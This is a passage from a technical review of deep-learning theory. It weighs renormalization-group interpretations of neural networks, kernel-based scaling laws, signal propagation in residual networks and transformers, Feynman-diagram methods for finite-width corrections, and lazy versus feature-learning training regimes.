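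Neurons in the same layer also have no distance between them, and shuffling them would leave the ensemble unchanged. Roberts points out that physical theories limit how many variables interact at once and allow each variable to interact only with its neighbours. A wide network has only the first restriction, and Roberts argues that without the second, the notion of space would have no meaning. A chain of 1,000 magnetic spins has 999 neighbouring pairs, but in a layer of 1,000 neurons, $V/n$ links all 499,500 pairs equally.

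Layers have neighbours, so a deep network resembles a one-dimensional chain with a whole layer at each site. The transfer-matrix method solves a chain of spins by summing over the spins one after another from one end, much as the recursions do with layers, but it is not in itself a renormalization group. The RG treatment of the same chain removes every second spin and finds the new coupling between those that remain. The equivalent for a network would be to remove every second layer and look for a network of half the depth with the same statistics.

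Whether the flow reduces the number of variables depends on what we count. A network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons has 50,000 preactivations for each input, and integrating over the first 49 layers leaves 1,000. But the flow compares one layer with the next, and if their widths are equal, the number of variables stays the same. The kernel does not shrink either, since for $N$ inputs it has $N(N+1)/2$ independent entries at every layer. By contrast, grouping the spins of a two-dimensional magnet into two-by-two blocks leaves a quarter as many variables.

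A layer need not lose any information about the input. In a tanh network with layers of equal width, the random weight matrices are square and invertible with probability 1, and tanh is invertible too. Given the weights, one can therefore recover the previous layer's preactivations from the current layer's, at least in exact arithmetic. The averaging discards the weights and the earlier preactivations, which identify the particular network, whereas in a magnet it discards fine detail of the pattern of spins.

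Rescaling has a partial counterpart in networks. After forming blocks, physicists shrink all lengths so that the blocks sit where the spins used to be, and they adjust the size of the block spins. A network has no lengths to shrink, but $C_W$ adjusts the size of the signal. Unlike rescaling in physics, which changes only the description of the system, changing $C_W$ changes the network itself.

The Gaussian distribution also plays a different role. In field theory, removing modes from a Gaussian theory leaves another Gaussian theory, so a quartic coupling that starts at zero stays at zero. A finite-width network starts with an exactly Gaussian first layer, but $V$ does not stay at zero. In a critical ReLU network with equal widths and $K = 1$, it is 5, 10 and 15 in the next three layers. Each layer adds the same amount, which arises because the layer has finitely many neurons, whereas a relevant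 coupling in physics normally grows by a constant factor at each step.

The layer flow therefore averages over earlier layers exactly, and it has fixed points and universality classes. Many repeated maps have these properties without being renormalization groups. The predictions about signals and trainability still hold, but the comparison with physics gives no extra reason to expect deep layers to keep the important features of an input and drop the rest.

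### Depth, inputs and weight variance

Several other constructions share the name or vocabulary of the renormalization group. Grosvenor and Jefferson wrote a field theory of networks that treats depth as a continuous dimension, like time. Such a theory can have a critical point and a correlation length, measured in layers, without any coarse-graining. Most of the objections above still apply if one interprets movement through depth in this theory as an RG flow.

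Halverson, Maiti and Stoner treated the output $z(x)$ as a field over the space of inputs, with a cutoff on the inputs. When the cutoff changes, the couplings must change with it to describe the same random networks, which gives "running" a clear meaning. Inputs also have distances between them, but the pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs may have little to do with whether both show a cat.

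Erbin, Lahoche and Samary followed a flow in the variance of the weights, using methods that do not require the non-Gaussian terms to be small. Weight variance can act like a scale because doubling all the weights that multiply the input has the same effect as doubling the input, so the output varies twice as fast across input space. Greenspan and colleagues, however, treat initialization variance, like width and learning rate, as a setting that selects a regime rather than a direction along which one can coarse-grain. Changing the weight variance changes the ensemble of networks, so calling the flow a coarse-graining requires showing that the different ensembles describe the same thing at different resolutions.

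Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024) note in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* that the meaning of scale varies a good deal among approaches that start from random networks. In some work on Bayesian inference, the flow runs opposite to the direction a theory of learning would suggest. It removes training data step by step and ends at a random network, so the properties that survive are the hardest to learn.

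### Removing what the data cannot determine

Howard and colleagues chose their scale by asking which parts of a function a given amount of data can determine. They follow Kenneth Wilson's version of RG, which removes modes starting with the finest. Their modes are the eigenfunctions $\phi_k(x)$ of an infinitely wide network's kernel, defined with respect to the input distribution, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. The eigenfunctions are uncorrelated over the data, and every function the network can learn is a sum of them. When $\lambda_k$ is large, $\phi_k$ contributes a lot to a typical random network's output.

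Suppose the target function contains an amount $y_k$ of $\phi_k$. After Gaussian-process regression on $P$ examples, the prediction contains on average

$$f_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + r/P}\;y_k ,$$

where $r$ is the ridge parameter, the variance of the noise that the method expects in the targets. The formula is an approximation for large $r$ and $P$. With $r = 1$ and $P = 100$, the network learns about 91% of a component with eigenvalue 0.1 but only 9% of one with eigenvalue 0.001. The boundary, where it learns half, is at $\lambda_k = r/P$.

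The components below the boundary still affect the learnable ones. They add random variation to the output at every training point, and the data cannot pin this variation down, so it acts like extra noise. Howard and colleagues integrate over these components a few at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and find that each step adds the removed eigenvalues to the ridge parameter:

$$r \;\rightarrow\; r + \sum_{\text{removed}} \lambda_k .$$

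They stop at the first learnable mode. This calculation assumes that the eigenfunctions' values over the data are nearly Gaussian, and that each step removes much less variance than the current $r$.

The method predicts how fast the error falls as the amount of data $P$ grows. The remaining error is roughly the sum of the squared target components $y_k^2$ over the unlearnable modes. In many real datasets the eigenvalues follow a power law, $\lambda_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. With a fixed ridge parameter, the number of learnable modes then grows like $P^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. If $y_k^2$ follows the same power law, the error falls like $P^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$.

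If the ridge parameter starts at zero, the removed modes supply all the noise. The number of learnable modes is then proportional to $P$, and the error falls like $P^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 1$, ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 3 with a fixed ridge parameter and 10 without one. Earlier work had found the exponent $\alpha$ another way, so the result is mainly a check on the method. Howard and colleagues call their derivation heuristic because the approximation is only just valid at the end of the flow.

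The method gives a new prediction when the eigenfunctions are not Gaussian. The effective noise then depends on the input, and training errors count for less where the noise is larger. Howard and colleagues tested this with a kernel that contains only two functions, $x$ and $x^2-1$, and the target $x^5 - 10x^3 + 15x$. For standard Gaussian inputs, the target is uncorrelated with both functions, so the usual theory predicts an average output of zero.

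Removing the $x^2-1$ mode changes the weight of an error at $x$ from 1 to $1 - (\lambda_2/r)(x^2-1)^2$, where $\lambda_2$ is that mode's eigenvalue. Under this weighting the target becomes correlated with $x$, so the method predicts a line with a small negative slope. In numerical experiments with 100 training points per dataset, the average output showed this effect. It was small, as expected, because the predicted slope is at most 0.03 in size when $r = 400$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$.

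### Scaling laws and universality

The flow above removes modes but does not rescale the ones that remain, so it does not show which couplings are relevant and which are irrelevant. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) adds this rescaling and a quartic interaction of strength $U$, which can represent either a finite-width correction or an extra term in the loss.

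One step of their flow removes all modes numbered between $\Lambda/b$ and $\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the highest mode and $b$ is slightly more than 1. It then multiplies the remaining mode numbers by $b$, so that the highest is again $\Lambda$, and rescales the output so that the kernel's term in the action keeps its form. Under this rescaling, $P/r$ grows like $b^{1+\alpha}$.

The interaction is harder to classify than in physics. Every pair $(k,k)$ interacts with every pair $(q,q)$, not only with those of similar mode number, and the modes are discrete. As a result, $U$ does not grow at one definite rate. The contribution is smaller by a factor of $b$ when two modes from the same pair average against each other. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the usual single exponent, the scaling dimension, with a range they call a scaling interval.

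If the squared target components fall as $k^{-(1+\beta)}$ and $\beta = 1 + \alpha$, the interval of exponents runs from $2\beta - 1$ to $2\beta$. For $\alpha = 0.2$ these exponents are 1.4 and 2.4, so rescaling by a factor of 2 multiplies the effect of the interaction by between 2.6 and 5.3. The interaction is relevant because the whole interval is positive.

More data shortens the flow, which stops at the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes. A larger training set moves that boundary towards smaller eigenvalues, leaving fewer modes to remove, so the interaction grows less. As $P$ increases, two networks with different values of $U$ become more alike and both approach the Gaussian prediction. Peraza Coppola and colleagues derive this universality. "Relevant" therefore has opposite practical consequences in the two theories, because adding layers makes a network less Gaussian while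 adding data makes it more Gaussian.

The approach to the Gaussian prediction can be very slow. The average loss per example has one part from the error of the average prediction and another from random variation around it. Each part falls as a power of $P$, and so do the corrections that $U$ causes. For $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the values in their simulations, the formulas give these exponents:

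| Part of the loss | Gaussian theory | Corrections from $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the average prediction | 0.25 | 0.42 and 0.50 |
| Random variation around it | 0.17 | 0.33 and 0.42 |

In the second row, the leading correction shrinks relative to the Gaussian term only as $P^{-1/6}$, so a 10% correction would still be 5% after the training set grew 64-fold. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore expect noticeable departures from Gaussian scaling at any realistic amount of data. They also note that the behavior changes when network size and training set grow together, a case in which other work finds marked departures from the Gaussian limit.

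In simulations with $U = 0.05$, their method predicted the average error in each mode better than the Gaussian theory or a first-order correction to it. The remaining discrepancies were largest near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes. They also used the flow to convert settings from one training-set size to another. Halving the data from 1,000 to 500 examples made the errors larger, but after they changed $r$ and $U$ according to the flow, the errors in the modes that both systems share matched those of the 1,000-example system.

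This is a stronger test of an RG than any that the layer recursions have passed, because it relates two systems of different sizes. But the theory assumes strong regularization (a large ridge parameter) and ignores the variation between random training sets. Under these assumptions the training and test errors have the same formula, which is a serious gap in a theory of scaling laws, since these usually concern test error. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave the comparison with real-world networks to future work.

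### A broader Wilsonian interpretation

*Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* extends the language of fixed points to all networks, including trained ones. It treats the infinite-width Gaussian process as a fixed point and finite-width effects as perturbations that may be relevant, irrelevant or marginal. It uses $yg - ag^2$, where $y$ and $a$ are constants, as the rate at which a coupling $g$ changes with scale, which would give a second fixed point at $g = y/a$, where the interaction does not vanish. The paper offers this rule as an illustration and does not derive it for any architecture. Peraza Coppola and colleagues derived a flow for one class of models and found no interacting fixed point of the usual kind, because the flow equations themselves change with scale.

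The paper supports its picture with plots for random networks with one hidden layer, where the error in the kernel falls like $n^{-1/2}$ and the fourth cumulant like $1/n$. Both rates follow from averaging $n$ independent terms, so they would be the same whether or not an RG description applied. The paper is best read as an interpretation. It acknowledges that the inputs of a network may have no natural distance or locality, that a complete theory of trained networks would need a better account of how optimization changes the action, and that gradient descent is not the same as renormalization.

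### What a learned feature could depend on

The layer flow is a poor tool for finding features because it integrates over the hidden preactivations, which researchers inspect when looking for features. It keeps the similarity between pairs of inputs, but only as an average over networks. A theory that treats depth as a continuous dimension has the same limitation if it keeps only such averages. A cutoff on inputs and a flow in weight variance do concern functions of the input. They can measure how far apart two inputs are or how rapidly a typical function varies, but neither quantity distinguishes whiskers from any other pattern of similar size.

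Kernel modes are the best candidates for what a renormalization step would remove. A learned feature, viewed as a function over inputs, is a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, so removing modes can leave it intact, blur it or delete it. Suppose a whisker detector consists mostly of eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. With 1,000 training images it might fall below the boundary and count as noise, but with a million it might be learnable.

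However, the eigenfunctions in these calculations come from a kernel that does not depend on the target, so only the amounts $y_k$ change with the task. An eigenfunction also need not correspond to a single thing that the network represents, since a whisker detector could be spread over thousands of eigenfunctions. Applying this kind of coarse-graining to the features of a trained network would require the eigenfunctions of a kernel that training has changed, such as the eNTK, and separate evidence that the network uses them.

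## Residual networks, transformers and diagrammatic methods

The recursions so far describe multilayer perceptrons. Modern language models are transformers, which also have attention, normalization and connections that skip layers. Physicists have extended the infinite-width part of the theory to transformers and used Feynman diagrams to make finite-width calculations much easier.

### Residual connections

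A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. In an appendix to their book, Roberts and Yaida study a simple version,

$$z_i^{(\ell+1)} = \gamma\, z_i^{(\ell)} + b_i^{(\ell+1)} + \sum_j W_{ij}^{(\ell+1)}\,\sigma\!\left(z_j^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much of the old signal passes straight through. The cross terms average to zero, as in a plain network, so the variances add:

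$$K^{(\ell+1)} = \gamma^2 K^{(\ell)} + C_b + C_W\, g(K^{(\ell)}).$$

In a ReLU network without biases, each layer multiplies the variance by $\gamma^2 + C_W/2$. The network is critical when this factor is 1, so for each $\gamma$ below 1 the critical value is $C_W = 2(1-\gamma^2)$. For tanh the critical value is $C_W = 1-\gamma^2$, and the variance at large depth is about $1/[2(1-\gamma^2)L]$. With $\gamma^2 = 0.9$, this is ten times the variance in a plain tanh network of the same depth.

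Engineers usually set $\gamma = 1$, which leaves no positive critical value of $C_W$. In a ReLU network with $\gamma = 1$ and $C_W = 2$, the variance would double at every layer and grow by a factor of almost 17 million after 24 layers. Transformers avoid this growth by normalizing the signal.

Residual connections also slow the growth of non-Gaussianity. In a critical ReLU network, the ratio of the four-point vertex $V$ to $K^2$ rises at each layer by

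$$\nu = (1-\gamma^2)(5-\gamma^2).$$

This is 5 for a plain network, 2.25 for $\gamma^2 = 0.5$ and 0.41 for $\gamma^2 = 0.9$.

Roberts and Yaida use $\nu$ to calculate an optimal aspect ratio $L/n$. Their criterion is the mutual information between two groups of output neurons in a random network, which measures how much one group's preactivations reveal about the other's. It is zero at infinite width and rises with $L/n$ at first, until a negative term in the expansion takes over. For $n_L$ output neurons the maximum is at

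$$\frac{L}{n} = \frac{4}{(20+3n_L)\,\nu}.$$

With ten outputs and a width of 1,000, the formula gives 16 layers for a plain ReLU network, 36 for $\gamma^2 = 0.5$ and 195 for $\gamma^2 = 0.9$. This agrees with the experience that residual connections make greater depth useful. The exact numbers are less reliable, because the negative term at the maximum is already two-thirds as large as the leading one, and later terms could easily shift the maximum. The criterion also doesn't take the task into account, and a depth that maximizes mutual information before training need not give the best accuracy afterwards.

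### Signals in a transformer

In *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023), Dinan, Yaida and Zhang applied the book's methods to transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and patches in images. It represents each token by $n$ numbers, where $n$ is the transformer's width. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and perceptron blocks process each token separately. Each block adds its result to the token's running signal through a residual connection with $\gamma = 1$.

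Before each block, layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's $n$ numbers and divides by their standard deviation. In a wide network this turns the covariance of two tokens, $K_{12}$, into their correlation, $K_{12}/\sqrt{K_{11}K_{22}}$. The block therefore receives a signal of size 1, however large the running signal has become.

A perceptron block has two weight matrices. If their variance constants are $C_W$ and $C_X$ and the activation function is ReLU, the variance of a token's signal follows

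$$K^{(\ell+1)} = K^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12\, C_W C_X .$$

The variance now grows by a fixed amount per block instead of a fixed factor. If both constants are 1 and the signal starts with variance 1, 24 blocks raise the variance to 13. Later blocks change the running signal proportionally less, and the last adds only about 4% to the variance. Layer normalization weakens the gradient through each block in the same proportion, which also prevents the gradient from growing exponentially.

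Each attention block has $H$ heads of width $d = n/H$. For every token, a head multiplies the normalized signal by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, each with $d$ components. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by $\sqrt d$. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. A final matrix combines the heads' outputs.

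Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the scores at a moderate size, because with random matrices the dot product is a sum of $d$ terms with random signs, and its typical size is $\sqrt d$. Dinan and colleagues show that the scores are Gaussian at leading order and independent between heads, with corrections of order $1/d$.

This makes the width of a head as important as the width of the network. The three test models have widths of 768, 1,024 and 2,048, but the number of heads rises in proportion, so the head width $d$ is 64 in all of them. Widening a transformer this way does not shrink the $1/d$ corrections.

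An attention block, like a perceptron block, adds an amount of order 1 to the kernel. The amount it adds for two tokens depends on the correlations between all the tokens they attend to. For example, if a head gave equal weight to every token, it would add the same vector to each of them and make them more alike.

### Initial variances and learning rates

For the weight matrices inside the blocks, Dinan and colleagues recommend the same rule as for multilayer perceptrons, a variance inversely proportional to the number of incoming signals. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the vocabulary, need a different rule. Each token is represented by one embedding, not a sum over the whole vocabulary, so the variance should be of order 1. The language models they studied usually had a standard deviation of 0.02, a variance of only 0.0004.

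Many language models reuse the input embeddings to calculate their outputs. There the sum does run over $n$ terms, so the theory divides the output by $\sqrt n$. Residual connections can carry a token's embedding through to the output, where the model takes its dot product with itself. In a simplified linear model, the output for the input token is then about $\sqrt n$, or 32 at width 1,024, while other outputs are of order 1. The architecture therefore biases an untrained network of this kind toward repeating the current token.

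The learning rates are chosen so that the NTK stays of order 1 as the network widens. For ordinary gradient descent, the rates for the matrices scale like $1/n$, as in multilayer perceptrons. Most transformers are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. The AdamW rates are therefore the gradient descent rates multiplied by the expected gradient size, about $1/\sqrt n$.

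| Parameters | Initial variance | Rate for gradient descent | Rate for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | order 1 | order 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Matrices in attention and perceptron blocks | order $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $n^{-3/2}$ |

Position embeddings get the same learning rates as word embeddings, so with either optimizer both should learn $n$ times faster than the matrices.

This calculation treats the NTK as fixed, so its learning rates are for a network whose features do not change. Training can break the assumption that the terms in the query-key dot product have random signs. If queries and keys become aligned, the sum can grow like $d$ rather than $\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 64$, a fully aligned score is eight times as large as a typical random one. Maximal-update scaling, an alternative scheme that preserves feature learning at large width, divides the dot product by $d$ for this reason.

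### Tests on images and text

Dinan and colleagues first trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the recommended learning rates with a single rate for all parameters, tuned both versions, and repeated the best settings with three random seeds. The recommended rates gave higher accuracy and fewer sudden spikes during training.

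Almost all of this gain came from giving the position embeddings a higher learning rate. After tuning, the matrices had nearly the same learning rate in both versions, about 0.001. Under the recommended scheme, the position embeddings had a learning rate 768 times that of the matrices, although they make up only about 0.2% of the parameters. Maximal-update scaling did worst of the four schemes in this test, and a hybrid of it and the recommended scheme did best.

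The language models learned to restore text with randomly masked words and shuffled sentences. In BART-large, with 405 million parameters, the standard settings gave a slightly lower final error, though the recommended ones gave better results when the learning rate was too low. Each version had only one run at its best setting, so the small difference may be due to chance. In R2C2, with 2.7 billion parameters, the recommended settings reduced the error faster. But those runs stopped after 15,000 of a planned 200,000 steps, and the researchers did not tune either version.

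These experiments support faster learning for position embeddings, but they hardly test the predicted dependence on width. A proper test would require training the same architecture at several widths and checking whether the best settings change as predicted.

### Feynman diagrams for preactivations

Finite-width calculations produce many terms, and most of the work is finding which ones matter at a given order in $1/n$. Particle physicists solve the same problem with Feynman diagrams, in which each line and junction stands for a factor in a formula. *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* (Banta, Cai and colleagues, 2023) works out rules for similar diagrams for the preactivations of multilayer perceptrons.

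The diagram for the four-point vertex has four outer lines, each representing a preactivation in layer $\ell+1$. The two lines on the left belong to one neuron and meet at a junction, and the two on the right belong to another neuron and meet at a second junction. An inner line connects each junction to a blob in the middle, which represents an average over layer $\ell$. Each inner line represents the deviation of the product of two activations of some neuron in layer $\ell$ from its mean, and each junction contributes a factor of $C_W/n$.

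The two inner lines may lead to the same neuron in layer $\ell$ or to different ones. There are $n$ ways to choose the same neuron, and the two junctions contribute $1/n^2$, so the total is of order $1/n$. There are about $n^2$ ways to choose different neurons, which cancels the $1/n^2$, but two different neurons are related only through their own four-point vertex, $V/n$. That total is also of order $1/n$. Adding the two gives, for a single input,

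$$V^{(\ell+1)} = C_W^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^4\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2\big]^2\Big) + \chi_\parallel^2\, V^{(\ell)} .$$

For a critical ReLU network with $K = 1$, the first term is $4\times(3/2 - 1/4) = 5$ and $\chi_\parallel = 1$, so $V$ rises by 5 per layer. The book's longer calculation gives the same result.

Banta and colleagues used the same rules to derive new recursions for correlators of six and eight preactivations. They also simplified the action, the negative log-probability of a layer's preactivations. In the book's version, some corrections are proportional to the ratio of two neighbouring widths, which is not small when the widths are equal. Banta and colleagues removed these corrections by adding fictitious variables, called ghosts, whose contributions have the opposite sign.

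The diagrams also explain why tuning the kernel is enough to stabilize a deep network. There are infinitely many higher correlators, which describe how individual networks differ from the average, but an engineer can adjust only $C_W$ and $C_b$. Each pair of outer lines in a diagram contributes the same susceptibility factor. If that factor is 1.05, a small change in the four-point correlator grows by a factor of $1.05^2$, or about 10%, per layer, and a change in the six-point correlator grows by a factor of $1.05^3$, or about 16%. When the susceptibility factor is 1, small changes in the correlators don't grow exponentially with depth.

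Banta and colleagues prove this for the universality classes of ReLU and tanh. Slower growth, such as that of $V/K^2$, remains.

### Diagrams for the training kernel

The original rules do not cover the NTK, because their derivation relies on preactivations being Gaussian once the layer below is fixed, and the NTK contains products of weights. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken added new kinds of lines for the NTK and its differentials. They proposed rules for these diagrams and proved that the rules reproduce the known recursions at order $1/n$.

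One result is a recursion, believed to be the first, for the leading correction to the average NTK. It needs only five diagrams. Two carry forward the corrections to the average covariance and the average NTK from the layer below. The other three contain $V$ and two quantities that describe how the NTK varies together with the preactivations.

Guillen and colleagues also proved that if the kernel $K$ is critical, every joint cumulant involving the NTK is critical too. Critical initialization therefore prevents exponential growth or decay in both the signals and the gradients of finite networks.

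Another theorem is that, for scale-invariant activation functions such as the ReLU, the average NTK between an input and itself has no finite-width correction at any order. Earlier work had shown this for the ReLU by other methods.

The reason is easiest to see for the ReLU. A neuron is active in half of all random networks, whatever the signal strength, so the average signal in one layer is exactly proportional to the average signal in the layer below. For two different inputs, the chance that both activate the neuron depends on the angle between their signals. That angle varies from network to network, and averaging a nonlinear function generally gives a different result from applying it to the average, so a correction appears. The theorem concerns only the average, and the NTK of an individual ReLU network still varies randomly.

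### Checks against random networks

Guillen and colleagues compared these results with simulated networks. All were untrained multilayer perceptrons, so the tests needed inputs at which to evaluate the kernels but no training targets.

| Activation function | Layers | Width | Random networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 4 | varied | 1,000,000 for the covariance, 100,000 for the NTK | close agreement with the corrected kernels above a width of about 20 |
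| ReLU | up to 30 | 200 | 1,000 | NTK grows linearly at $C_W = 2$, exponentially above it, and decays below it |
| ReLU | 4 | varied | 5,000,000 | no correction for one input, a correction for two that fades with width |

The GELU test used kernels evaluated for two different inputs. The infinite-width values were visibly inaccurate in narrow networks, and the first correction removed most of the error.

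A width of 20 is encouragingly small, but it applies to four-layer networks. Corrections depend mainly on $L/n$, which is 0.2 here, so a 100-layer network would need a width of about 500 for the same ratio. The simulations also test averages over very many untrained networks, not the formula for a trained network's output.

### What the theory covers in a language model

Dinan and colleagues give leading-order equations for the average signal strength, the similarity between tokens and the average NTK in a transformer at initialization. The equations cover the embeddings, attention, layer normalization, perceptron blocks and output. The researchers left out the finite-width corrections because these would have made the paper about four times as long. Their work therefore gives no four-point vertex or optimal aspect ratio.

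The diagrams provide such corrections for multilayer perceptrons. Banta and colleagues named transformers as a possible next step, and Guillen and colleagues see no conceptual obstacle to including other architectures. Other work on signals in transformers includes *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), which presents a signal-propagation theory for language models, and *Don't be lazy* (2025), on compute-efficient deep transformers.

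The transformer equations describe how the outputs respond to small training steps while the NTK stays fixed. Roberts and Yaida's formulas for a changing NTK apply to multilayer perceptrons. The perceptron blocks in a transformer resemble these networks, but the formulas do not carry over directly because the blocks' inputs come from attention blocks that also change during training.

Dinan and colleagues leave open how batch size, text length, vocabulary size and word frequency affect the best settings. Word frequency could matter a lot, because most embeddings receive little or no gradient from a small batch and AdamW can amplify the noise in small gradients. Their equations also omit some common components of recent models, such as position encodings that rotate the queries and keys, and routers that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks.

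The equations also do not give individual attention heads different roles, because every head in a block has the same statistics in the random ensemble. In a trained language model, one head may copy earlier text while another links a pronoun to its noun. These roles depend on the trained query and key matrices, which the theory describes only by the variance of their random initial values.

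## Rival accounts of feature learning, 2019 to 2026

In Roberts and Yaida's theory, a network learns features only because its width is finite, and its features change less as it gets wider. Other researchers have shown that this depends on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. Under a different scaling, features change substantially even in an infinitely wide network, so feature learning need not be a 1/width effect.

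### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the fixed kernel to the scale of a model's output. They call training lazy if the model stays close to its linear approximation around the starting parameters until training ends. For squared error, this happens when

$$\kappa = \|h_0 - y\|\,\frac{\|D^2h\|}{\|Dh\|^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. Here $h_0$ is the initial output, $y$ is the target, and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. Roughly, $\kappa$ is the fraction by which the first derivatives change while the model fits the target.

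A model with a single parameter and no neurons can be lazy, even though width plays no part in it. Take $h(w) = \alpha(w^2 - 1)$, which starts at $w = 1$ with output 0 and is trained to output 1. If $\alpha = 1$, the parameter moves to 1.41 and the derivative of the output rises by 41%. If $\alpha = 100$, the parameter moves only to 1.005 and the derivative rises by 0.5%.

Under the usual scaling, $\kappa$ shrinks as a network gets wider. For a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and a factor $\alpha(n)$ in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues bound $\kappa$ by terms of order $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/(n\,\alpha(n))$. Both terms vanish at large width if $\alpha(n) = 1/\sqrt n$. If $\alpha(n) = 1/n$, the second term does not vanish, which allows features to change.

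"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" (2019) reports experiments in which small ReLU networks were trained to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons. When the initial weights were small, the student's neurons turned towards the directions of the teacher's three neurons. When the initial weights were large, the student's neurons barely moved, although the network still fitted its training points, which the paper calls lazy training. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, the lazier networks had larger test errors.

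They also tested widened versions of two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the networks reached test accuracies of 89.7% and 91.0%. Multiplying their outputs by ten million to force lazy training reduced these to 61.7% and 56.7%. The drop is good evidence that the ordinary networks were not lazy, but it exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by fixing the features. Much of the drop came from the lazy networks training badly, since they classified only 61% and 55% of their training images correctly. Two other methods with features fixed in advance reached 82% and 84%.

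### Features that change at infinite width

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out which scalings allow feature learning as the width grows. The earlier network with one hidden layer has input weights $w_i$, output weights $a_i$ and a factor $1/\sqrt n$ in front of the sum over neurons. Replacing that factor with $1/n$ shrinks the gradient for each $w_i$ by a factor of $\sqrt n$. If the learning rate is also multiplied by $n$, each step moves $w_i$ about $\sqrt n$ times as far as before.

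| | Factor $1/\sqrt n$ | Factor $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | order 1 | order $n$ |
| Output before training | order 1 | order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Change in each $w_i$ | order $1/\sqrt n$ | order 1 |
| Change in the output | order 1 | order 1 |
| Change in the NTK | order $1/n$ | order 1 |

The last row follows from two contributions to the kernel. The first-order changes mostly cancel across neurons, as before, because the $a_i$ have random signs. The second-order changes are proportional to $a_i^2$, so they do not cancel. With the factor $1/\sqrt n$, both contributions are of order $1/n$. With the factor $1/n$, the first is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the second of order 1, so the change in the kernel does not vanish as the width grows.

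Yang and Hu's maximal-update scaling extends this to deep networks. The output weights start with a typical size of $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and the hidden layers have learning rates $n$ times larger than under the NTK scaling. The output weights have to be this small because training moves each hidden neuron in a direction that depends on the sign of its output weight, so the neurons' effects on the output add up. If $n$ neurons each move by order 1, output weights of size $1/\sqrt n$ would change the output by order $\sqrt n$, which grows without limit as the network widens, while weights of size $1/n$ keep the change at order 1.

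Yang and Hu also proved a theorem covering all scalings by powers of the width, for tanh and a smooth approximation to the ReLU. If training is stable and changes the output, the infinite-width limit at fixed depth and training time either learns features or has a fixed kernel, but not both. Therefore, no such limit follows a Taylor expansion in which the kernel changes only a little, and the 1/width formulas do not approximate any infinitely wide network of fixed depth that learns features. They can still be correct as finite-width corrections, which is how Roberts and Yaida derive them.

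Yang and Hu computed the feature-learning limit for Word2Vec, a method that represents words as vectors so that similar words lie close together. This limit was more accurate on word analogies than the fixed-kernel limit, and finite networks approached its accuracy as they grew wider. When the vectors were plotted, the names of American cities and states formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit, while the fixed-kernel vectors looked random. If feature learning in these networks were only a 1/width effect, wider networks would have done worse on the analogies.

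### A family of scalings

*Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (Yaida, 2022) describes a family of scalings, indexed by a number $s$ between 0 and 1, that runs from the NTK scaling at $s = 0$ to the maximal-update scaling at $s = 1$. Compared with the NTK scaling, each member divides the initial variances of the last layer by $n^s$ and multiplies the learning rates of all earlier layers by $n^s$.

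Yaida derived the family from two requirements in the book: signals must be stable, and every layer must contribute equally to the NTK. Signals may change size at the output layer, which leaves $s$ free. Before training, the hidden layers have the same statistics for every $s$, so the critical values of $C_W$ and $C_b$ also apply to maximal-update networks.

The size of the change in the NTK depends on

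$$\gamma = \frac{L}{n^{1-s}} .$$

For 10 layers of width 10,000, $\gamma$ is 0.001 at $s = 0$ and 0.1 at $s = 1/2$. At $s = 1$, it does not depend on the width. If the depth is fixed and $s$ is below 1, $\gamma$ falls to zero as the width grows and the kernel freezes, as Yang and Hu's theorem requires. But $\gamma$ can stay constant if the depth grows too. When the width quadruples, the depth has to quadruple at $s = 0$ and double at $s = 1/2$.

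An intermediate $s$ also allows feature learning to be much larger than the random variation between networks. At $s = 0$, the change in the kernel and its variation between networks are both of order $L/n$, so a network that learns more features is also less predictable. At $s = 1/2$, the example above has variation of order 0.001 and feature learning of order 0.1. The leading effect of the dNTK remains of order $L/n$ for every $s$, while the effect of the ddNTKs is of order $\gamma$. The quadratic model leaves out the ddNTKs, so for $s$ above 0 it misses the main source of feature learning in a large network.

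This answers part of the challenge by showing that, when $\gamma$ is small, an expansion around the initial kernel can describe very large networks that learn features. Yaida concludes that when $\gamma$ is of order 1, as it is under the maximal-update scaling, the expansion cannot be cut off after a few terms and other methods are needed. The paper contains no experiments and leaves open which value of $s$ is best for training.

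### Dynamical mean-field theory

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) describes how kernels change during training without assuming that the change is small. It treats each neuron in a very wide layer as an independent draw from one distribution throughout training. The kernels are averages over that distribution, which in turn depends on the kernels.

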